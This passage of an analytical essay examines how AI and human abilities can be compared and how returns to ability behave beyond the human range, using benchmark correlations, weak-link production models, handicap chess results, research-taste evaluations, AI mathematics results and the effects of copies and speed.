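More data would make these positions more precise, but the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that there is a single correct scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. To combine them into one number, someone has to decide how much each goal counts. If one reasonable formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another reasonable formula will give a very different result.

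Suppose an AI scores 90 on science questions and 40 on visual puzzles, while a person scores 60 on both. If the two tests count equally, the AI leads 65 to 60. If puzzles count for 70% of the total, the person leads 60 to 55.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image-recognition system might identify most objects reliably but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such errors show that a system lacks intelligence, any more than falling for optical illusions shows that people lack it. They are equally sceptical of high IQ scores as evidence of broad ability in AI. Solving IQ-test puzzles may go with broader abilities in people, but that correlation may not extend to AI.

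Psychologists have a related condition for comparing groups, called measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not treat AI scores on human tests as measures of human traits without checking that this condition holds. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Greenblatt's conversion of exam results into SDs is valid only if the condition holds at least roughly. If it fails, an AI that gains 1 SD on an exam may not have gained as much ability as a person with the same improvement.

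One way to check is to compare which questions people and AI find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on questions from the SAT, the US medical licensing exam and an English reading test. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. The models also estimated how hard students would find each question, and their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The difficulty implied by the models' own mistakes matched the difficulty for students even less well.

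Other researchers have found somewhat closer agreement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports correlations of up to about 0.33 and 0.39 on two medical exams, using the probability that models gave to the right answer. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. A conversion from AI scores to human ability might therefore work tolerably for one exam but badly for another.

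People and AI models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen empty ones. The 11 people in the study scored almost perfectly once they could see their past moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The AI models could always see their past moves, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture, although the text contained no new information.

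This is a strong case against a general ranking of people and AI, but some comparisons are still possible. If an AI is better than the best humans at every skill, it ranks above them under any weights. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires a lead at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it largely avoids this problem. The size of the lead still depends on the weights. An AI that is 2 SDs ahead at some tasks and 10 SDs ahead at others could have an average lead anywhere between the two.

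### What AI models' scores have in common

The main reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that an AI model that outscores another on one test usually outscores it on very different tests too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

People who do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Since 1904, psychologists have summarised this pattern with a general factor, a weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the figure was 66%. It was about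 half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider range of benchmarks.

A single number is therefore a useful summary for comparing AI models. But the factor behind it need not be the one psychologists find in people. Suppose a researcher gave tests of reading, arithmetic and running to children aged 5 to 15. Older children would do better on all three, so the scores would share a strong common factor, even though running has little to do with reading.

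AI models differ in size much as these children differ in age. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Adults do not differ in a comparable way, since even brain size explains little of the variation in IQ.

Newer models also tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain only part of that share. The models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

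According to Epoch AI's analysis, the common factor might reflect either one deep ability that improves performance on every task or many unrelated abilities that companies improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The analysis also found a weaker second factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", which describes models that are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This is slight evidence for many unrelated abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and that focus did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

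The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect common factor among AI models would not place them on a human scale, as these invented scores show:

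| | Reading | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 |
| Model C | 80 | 15 |
| Average person | 70 | 85 |

The two tests have a correlation of 1 across the three models, so a single number fully describes how the models differ. Yet Model B matches the average person at reading and scores 75 points below the average person at puzzles. The common factor describes differences between models, so a weakness they all share does not affect it. An index can therefore rank AI models sensibly and still put average people above experts.

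### What one weak step does to output

AI models are far better than people at some skills and far worse at others. How this uneven profile affects output depends on how a job combines those skills.

Imagine a job with ten steps, all of which must succeed. A person who succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the job 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps but only 30% of the time at the tenth. Its average is higher than the person's, but it finishes the job 0.99⁹ × 0.3 = 27% of the time. The table also shows what happens if the AI improves or gets help:

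| Who does the job | Nine steps | Tenth step | Average | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| AI | 99% | 30% | 92% | 27% |
| AI, now perfect at the nine steps | 100% | 30% | 93% | 30% |
| AI, with a person doing the tenth step | 99% | 90% | 98% | 82% |
| AI, with the tenth step repaired | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing the weak step would more than triple the AI's output, while perfecting the steps it already does well would barely help. The AI would produce more than the person once its success rate on the weak step passed about 38%.

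A forecaster who used the human curve would overestimate how often the AI finishes the job. Suppose people are equally good at all ten steps, so that someone who averages 92% finishes the job about 44% of the time. Reading the AI's average off that curve also gives 44%, but the true figure is 27%. For any given average, the chance of finishing such a job is highest when the success rate is the same at every step, so the human curve always overestimates a worker whose success rate varies between steps.

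The human curve can also lead people to underestimate later progress. Fixing the tenth step raises the AI's average by only 7 percentage points but its output by 63. Someone who had watched the AI improve at the other nine steps for years, with little effect on finished work, might wrongly conclude that returns to ability had levelled off.

This example is a simple case of the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model. The model is named after the minor part whose failure in cold weather caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode (Collins, 2013, *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development*). Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. He showed that output and wages then rise steeply with skill, and that the most skilled workers end up working together.

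Each worker's care is worth more when the others are careful too. If a job is finished only when all ten workers succeed, and nine of them each succeed 90% of the time, replacing a tenth worker who succeeds 90% of the time with one who succeeds 99% of the time raises the share of finished jobs by about 3.5 percentage points. If the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the same replacement raises it by about 8 points. A firm with excellent workers can therefore afford to pay more for another one.

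By the same arithmetic, AI companies have a strong reason to fix weak steps. In the ten-step job, one more percentage point of success at the weak step adds about 0.9 points to the share of finished jobs, while one more point at any of the strong steps adds less than 0.3. A weakness that greatly reduces the share of finished jobs may therefore not last long if training can fix it. Training is less likely to help if the tenth step requires a legal signature or a customer's trust.

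### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Not every job is limited by its weakest part. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are much richer than others, considers both weak links, where a problem at any point can reduce output, and superstar effects, where the best performers matter most.

Suppose there are ten independent methods for solving a problem, and only one needs to work. A person has a 10% chance of success with each, so their chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. An AI has a 1% chance with nine of the methods and a 90% chance with the tenth. Its average chance per method is almost the same as the person's, but it solves the problem 91% of the time. The AI's uneven profile is an advantage here, so a forecast from the human curve would be too low.

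This is most realistic when failed attempts have minor consequences and someone can recognise a success. In mathematics, for example, a single good idea for a proof can settle a question even after time wasted on bad ones. Greenblatt's argument that an AI can switch to another approach when one stops producing results also applies best to problems like this.

In other jobs, skills add up. A student who is weak at geometry can make up the marks in algebra, and an analyst who writes slowly can compensate by reading quickly. The lab's four-skill model assumes benchmarks work this way, because it adds the weighted abilities together. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needed every skill at once, but the computation did not converge. The model's success at predicting test scores is therefore no evidence that strengths make up for weaknesses in a long project.

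A worker can sometimes also make a chain of steps less likely to fail by repeating a step that went wrong. If the AI in the ten-step job can detect when the weak step has failed, and can repeat it without harm, three attempts raise its success rate at that step from 30% to 66%. It then finishes the whole job 60% of the time. Without a reliable check, it would carry the mistake into the next step.

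Many large projects combine work where one great success is enough with work where a single failure can stop the project. A company looking for a new drug may need only one good molecule out of thousands of candidates, so a single outstanding skill can be enormously valuable. The company then has to manufacture the drug safely, find the right dose, run the trials and satisfy the regulator, and a failure at any of these can keep the drug off the market. An AI that was superb at finding molecules but poor at designing trials could multiply the number of candidates while barely changing the number of approved drugs.

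## Returns measured beyond the best humans

In a few kinds of work, AI systems already outperform the best people, so researchers can measure output above the human range instead of extrapolating to it. Most of these cases are games or tasks whose results are quick to check. Some of the measurements extend less far beyond the best humans than they first appear to.

### What a knight is worth

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for many years. The Elo system converts a rating lead of *d* points into an expected score, where a draw counts as half a win:

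expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 400-point rating lead is expected to score 91% of the available points, rising to 99% with an 800-point lead and 99.9% with a 1,200-point lead. Once a program wins almost every game, further improvement barely changes its results. Players get around this by giving odds, which means removing some of the stronger side's pieces before the game starts. These games show how much missing material a given rating lead can make up for.

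In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against the chess program Stockfish 14 with several handicaps on the program. With a rating of about 1,100 against Stockfish's 3,549, titotal had less than one chance in a million of winning an even game. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it lost about half of a handful of games. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one, a success rate of about 2%.

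titotal won mainly by swapping pieces. On the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the side with the queen has 30% more. After each side loses its bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces with which to set traps. Missing a rook hurt Stockfish much less, because rooks do little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

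The value of a piece depends on who is playing. titotal quotes estimates by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has given odds in many games and now helps run a handicap chess program. Each row of the table shows two players who would have a roughly even game if the stronger one started without a knight.

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
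| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |

Kaufman thinks a knight is worth only about 50 rating points between average eight-year-olds, since either child may soon lose a piece by accident. He puts it at around 1,000 when the weaker player is an International Master, the title below grandmaster. No person is rated 1,000 points above an International Master, so that figure describes games against computers. Even in games between people, the rating value of material varies about twelvefold.

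These estimates allow a rough test of extrapolation. A straight line through the four pairs in the table, extended to an engine rated 3,550, predicts that the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,600, a strong grandmaster, if the engine started without one of its knights.

### Programs trained for handicaps

Real programs fall on both sides of that prediction. Komodo Dragon, one of the strongest ordinary engines, won 3 of 21 games and drew 8 against grandmasters when it started without a knight. A version of Leela trained for handicap games then won 14 of 18 games and drew 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). If the opponents were about equally strong, the two results differ by about 400 rating points at the same handicap. Leela later won six games, drew seven and lost one against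 another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

An ordinary chess engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply. This is a poor guide for a side that is a piece down, because every move loses against the best replies. The handicap version of Leela learned from games against a program that imitates human play, so it can choose moves that people tend to answer badly. It also avoids trades and keeps the position complicated.

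More calculation can even make such a program weaker. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that examining more positions per move helped only up to about 800 positions when the program played without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, the program played more like an ordinary engine and did worse. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that analyses online games, gives the likely reason: a deeper search finds the reply that defeats the program's own trap, so the program drops the trap even though a person might well have fallen for it. A new search method reduced this problem and gained Leela about 150 rating points against people.

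Leela's later results include matches against some of the world's best players:

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical (hours) | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
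| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Won 22–9 |
| Queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3,000 at one-minute chess on the site Lichess | 1 minute | Scored 81% in 446 games |

Kaufman posted the Caruana, Benjamin and one-minute results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). He reported the Nakamura matches in another thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), and added that Nakamura had drawn a very fast match in which Leela played without a queen.

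Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the prize challenge that included the games against Xiong. Grandmasters and International Masters played more than 400 games at that time limit, and only Xiong scored above 50%.

Games played without a queen show that an ordinary chess rating is a poor guide to strength in handicap play. In *Human odds games*, Kaufman, whose own rating was about 2,400, says that when he gives up a queen he is level with a player rated about 1,000. Stockfish is more than 1,100 points stronger than Kaufman, yet titotal's ten games suggest that it did no better than he did without a queen. But Leela, without a queen, is level in blitz with players close to International Master strength, who are rated more than 1,000 points above the players Kaufman is level with. These comparisons mix rating systems and time limits, but those differences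 can't explain the whole gap.

A forecaster who knew only that both programs were far above the best humans could therefore have been wrong in either direction. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that when work began two years earlier, probably nobody imagined Leela would beat grandmasters by wide margins after starting without one of its rooks.

Engines also handle some chess positions much worse than others. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which one side has more pieces but cannot break through a blocked defence. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, which the post rates at 3,700, calculates that the side with more pieces is winning.

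Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning may stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, although they have time to think. The paper's guess is that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

The Jerusalem event avoided much of this problem because the players met in person, had plenty of time and could win money. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,321 there, compared with 2,909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Giving the humans more time thus lowered its performance rating by nearly 600 points. Leela still moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer.

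### Designing experiments

Handicap chess measures how well skill replaces material, but forecasts of AI progress depend more on how well skill replaces computing power. The AI Futures Project started from an estimate that top researchers have 3.7 times the research taste of median ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured part of that taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. This is the P-Zero Research test whose early results led the forecasters to make their curve steeper.

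Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The AI under test described each experiment in words. A second AI wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results, and the first planned the next step. The second AI was the same model in every attempt, which largely separated research taste from coding skill. Twenty-four human experts also worked through this second AI, but planned their experiments without AI help. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor made for AI work.

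The test measures taste as efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and an AI reaches it in 20, the AI has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

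This result does not yet put the AI clearly above the best humans. With 24 experts and eight problems, the best attempt on each problem was typically the best of about three. If expert ability follows a bell curve, the best of three experts is on average 0.85 SD above the average expert. On the AI Futures Project's original curve, 2.3 times the taste corresponds to another 2 SDs. Opus 5.5 would then be about 2.8 SDs above the average expert, slightly below the 99.9th percentile, with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.3 SDs.

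That conversion assumes the human curve, so we can't use it to test that curve. A test needs a separate measure of the AI's ability, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Taste doubled with every 15.7 points on the index up to December 2025, and with every 4.6 points since then. The curve became much steeper as models approached the experts' level, whereas we would expect it to flatten if returns levelled off there.

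The forecasters' values implied that taste doubles about every 8 points, under the settings Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. At that rate, a 20-point gain would increase taste about 6-fold, compared with about 20-fold at the measured rate. The human-based forecast was therefore probably too low, although the 95% interval for the measured rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, just includes it.

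With the measured rate, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 88% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, up from 51%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent rate will continue and that the parts of taste they did not test will improve just as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores from the same experiments, setting a weak starting solution at 0 and the best expert attempt at 1. Models' scores on this scale have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, while the efficiency measure has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025.

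Both can be true because results improve slowly late in a project. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.05 with each doubling of computing time and reaches 1 after 40 hours. An AI that is always 0.05 ahead scores 1.05 after 40 hours, only 5% better. But it reached 1 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so it counts as having twice the expert's taste.

The right measure of output depends on what is scarce. A company that could use any amount of extra computing power would value the 20 saved hours highly, because it could spend them on another problem, but a company that needed the best possible result on this problem would gain only the 5%.

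The AI's lead also came from using known methods well. An AI classified 540 final solutions from 18 models by originality and found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a standard method, 72% combined existing methods and 8% substantially changed an existing method. TasteVal therefore shows strong returns to choosing and combining ideas over 40 hours of computing, but gives little evidence about what more ability would add to work that needs a new idea.

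### Choosing what to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem to solve. Deciding which problems deserve attention is another part of taste, and AI does worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%.

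An AI wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least 2 points apart. They then checked that researcher's preference against scores from people who were not in the same discussion.

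The human figure of 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues report that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the people could discuss and revise their answers while the models could not. The reply was that varying how long a model reasons is more principled. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way did not improve consistently.

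Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on this test. If two researchers each identify the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they agree is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 87%. A judge who was always right would then match a researcher's preference only 87% of the time, 10 points above the rate at which researchers agree with each other. If researchers share some mistaken preferences, that judge would score even lower. TASTE can show that AI is worse than people, but it would be a poor measure of how much better than people an AI had become.

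A second study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with what human research communities went on to publish. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at stating the same ideas. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and they gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Unusual AI ideas in this sample were therefore mostly weaker rather than overlooked opportunities, which partly answers the worry that models score badly because their ideas are better than the human ones.

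Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance on TASTE, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work. Human experience would have suggested otherwise, because a person who could design experiments as well as the best current models would usually also be good at judging proposals. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found a similar separation. Models' scores on a test of choices that arise during long tasks had a correlation of 0.63 with their scores on a well-known coding benchmark, so coding ability accounted for only about 39% of the variance in scores on the first test.

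### Open problems in mathematics

Every human scores zero on unsolved mathematical problems, so a curve fitted to human scores has no trend to extend and cannot predict whether somewhat more ability would solve none of them or half.

Evidence on this question has recently started to come from AI models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model in February 2026 on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge made up of research problems that leading mathematicians had solved but not published. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, counted at least five as solved. The problems were within human reach, since the mathematicians had already solved them, though at least two had been open for years before that.

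In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems in areas from geometry to cryptography. None of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI said the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, the ten successes don't show whether the model solves most such problems or very few.

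OpenAI's next release, in October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

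This is strong evidence against a limit just above the best humans. If returns to mathematical ability stopped there, the model should have made almost no progress on problems that people had left unsolved. The evidence also supports Tom Davidson's suggestion that an AI more capable than any person could find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone to find before.

The 9% is only one point on the curve, and estimating the slope requires at least one more, such as the share of the same 4,000 problems that a weaker or stronger model could solve. Some open problems are open because few people have tried them, so solving one does not always require more ability than the best mathematician has. The August problems are better evidence of such ability because they were of substantial interest to mathematicians and had still resisted progress for ten years or more.

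A model that fails on 91% of problems can still produce hundreds of useful results in mathematics, although a surgeon or pilot with the same failure rate would be useless. The difference is that failed attempts at a proof do little harm, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

### Predicting results

Forecasting is a test of the opposite expectation, that returns should be small because people are already close to the limit. In the comparison of geopolitical forecasts that Astral Codex Ten discussed, AI was still slightly behind professional forecasters, so the comparison can't show the returns to ability beyond the best people. It also doesn't establish how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

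Jaffe and Sherburn did estimate the irreducible error, though for a different kind of forecast. They gave AI models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They divided every error by the typical change from one score to the next, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change.

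Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random starting points. The scores varied so much that even someone who knew the true average for each experiment would have had an error of about 0.21. The real minimum is probably higher, because the second AI could also carry out the same description in slightly different ways, and they did not measure that variation.

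The models had closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, leaving an error of around 0.41. Perfect judgement could therefore at most halve that error. The error has also fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. No people made predictions in this test, so it does not show whether the models are above or below the human range.

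These results contrast with the efficiency results, although both come from the same research problems. Models have improved slowly at predicting the result of a single experiment but quickly at reaching a good result through many experiments. This is probably because small improvements in judgement add up over a long series of choices. A researcher who can stop bad experiments early and build on good ones does not need to predict any single result very accurately. Better general planning could also explain some of the gain.

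### Which tasks reward more ability

Results from fast handicap chess, efficient experimentation and open mathematical problems suggest steep returns. In mathematics and experimentation, the AI or someone else can check whether an attempt has succeeded, discard the failures and try again. In chess, the AI's opponent makes mistakes and gives it many chances to exploit them. The results on predicting experiments suggest flatter returns, because chance limits how accurate even the most able predictor can be. The tests of research proposals show AI performing below people, so they provide no evidence about returns above the human range.

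To test how much a clear measure of success matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores for four of their problems, so the AI had to judge for itself whether a solution was good. Claude Opus 5.0 had 1.12 times the taste of the best experts on the original versions of these problems, but only 0.54 times with the scoring hidden. The ratio for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

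With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the AI because the human experts could see their scores, and they might have lost just as much if their scores had been hidden too. But the two models lost similar proportions of their efficiency, which suggests that hiding scores may lower an AI's output at every level of ability without flattening the curve. If so, steep returns might also appear in research without clear measures of success, but later.

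In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. This habit does limited harm when a reliable score soon exposes a false lead, but it could do much more in a field where that takes years.

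The benefit of extra thinking also varies. In TasteVal, a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments was about 1.4 times as efficient as the normal one, though the difference could be due to chance. In *The Tasteful Agent*, a larger reasoning budget did not improve models' choices, and models reasoned longest where they were least accurate. The paper's explanation is that the evidence needed to make the right choice appeared only in later work. If that is right, a more able AI would have chosen little better without first trying one of the options.

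In contests, the return to ability depends on how many mistakes the other side makes. At the Jerusalem tournament, everyone who beat the chess engine Leela after starting with an extra rook played with at least 97% accuracy, a measure that compares a player's moves with those of a strong engine. People who played at 90–92% accuracy sometimes lost. Leela's advantage came from these few errors, and it shrank considerably when players had more time to think.

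No amount of skill would make up for a missing queen against an opponent who made no serious mistakes. The organisers of the 2026 challenge made anyone they suspected of using an engine ineligible for the prize. With an engine's help, even a weak player could keep the advantage of an extra queen and win easily. The steep returns in handicap chess therefore depend on playing unaided people, and would largely disappear if both sides had strong programs to advise them.

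## Copies and speed

A human ability-output curve describes individual workers, and the most able of them are scarce. A company with 100 researchers might have one who produces as much as 3.7 median colleagues, the ratio the AI Futures Project started from, but it can't employ that person 100 times. If the other 99 are median researchers and everyone's output adds up, the company produces as much as 102.7 median researchers. With 100 copies of its best researcher, it would produce as much as 370, even though the copies are no more able than the original.

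Copying also makes pay a worse guide to the value of ability. Top lawyers and surgeons can charge so much partly because few people have their skills. An AI company can run another copy of its best model for the cost of computing.

### Three uses for better software

More effective compute can produce better thinking, more copies or faster thinking. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase gives three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, in addition to the 1.2 SD gain in quality. Six such increases multiply the number of copies by 729, which he rounds to a thousand, and the speed by nearly four.

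| | When AI fully automates AI research | After six tenfold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent workers at human speed | 1 million | 4 billion |

The starting speed of 50 comes from multiplying four guesses. Greenblatt allows a factor of 3 for working at all hours without tiring, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying how long the AI thinks or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down partly because he worries it is too high. If each factor were a quarter smaller, the product would be about 19.

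He expects a company to want all three gains, even if it could put everything into quality. Some work benefits more from extra workers than from cleverer ones, and a company in a hurry needs smaller models that it can train quickly.

### Which gains can replace which

A worker who thinks 50 times as fast as a person can usually replace 50 copies of that person, because it can finish 50 unrelated tasks, one after another, in the time the person takes for one. The copies can't always replace the fast worker, because in many tasks each step needs the result of the one before. For example, 50 people can't follow a long argument in a fiftieth of the time by reading a page each.

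Running more copies of a weaker model can make up for its lower quality when many attempts are possible and someone can recognise a success. Suppose a strong model has a 10% chance of proving a certain theorem at each attempt and a weaker model has a 1% chance. If the attempts are independent, the strong model needs about 44 attempts for a 99% chance of success and the weaker one needs about 459, so roughly ten times as many copies make up the difference. But if the weaker model's chance is zero, no number of copies will help. Copies also help little when nobody can tell which of the 459 attempts succeeded, because picking it out takes judgement that the weaker model lacks.

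### Diminishing returns to copies

Adding workers usually raises output less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. A common way to write this is

output = *N*^*λ*

where *N* is the number of workers and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *λ* at 0.5, a hundred times as many copies produce ten times the output, and Greenblatt's thousandfold increase produces about 32 times. In Davidson's round numbers, tripling the number of researchers made progress 1.5 times as fast. This implies a *λ* of about 0.37, and a thousandfold increase would then give only 13 times the output.

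These exponents describe people, and copies of an AI might coordinate better. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that one AI can pass its entire memory to another, so a new copy needs no training or briefing. People can keep only a few colleagues informed at once, which is one reason large organisations have so many layers of managers, but an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee.

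### Steps that speed can't shorten

A faster worker still has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a training run to finish. If a fraction *f* of a job takes a fixed time and the worker does the rest *s* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. At Greenblatt's two speeds it gives these results:

| Share of the job that takes a fixed time | Thinking 50 times as fast | Thinking 200 times as fast | Upper limit |
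|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1% | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a tenth of a job takes a fixed amount of time, speeding up the rest from 50 to 200 times human speed makes the whole job only about 13% faster. Genewein and colleagues expect this to matter even in AI research, where researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for ever larger experiments.

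Better judgement can raise the limit by reducing the number of slow steps. Suppose a project takes a person 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast would finish in about 10.5 hours, nearly all of it waiting. If its research taste also let it run half as many experiments, it would finish in about half that time. Good taste saves a human researcher some waiting too, but waiting is only a tenth of that person's project, so choosing experiments well matters more as thinking gets faster.

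When AI speeds up some stages of research more than others, the bottleneck moves to the slower ones, such as testing. Suppose a scientist used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all 10. If AI lets the scientist think of 50 and test 15, the backlog of untested hypotheses grows by 35 a month, even though output has risen by half.

### Copies share mistakes

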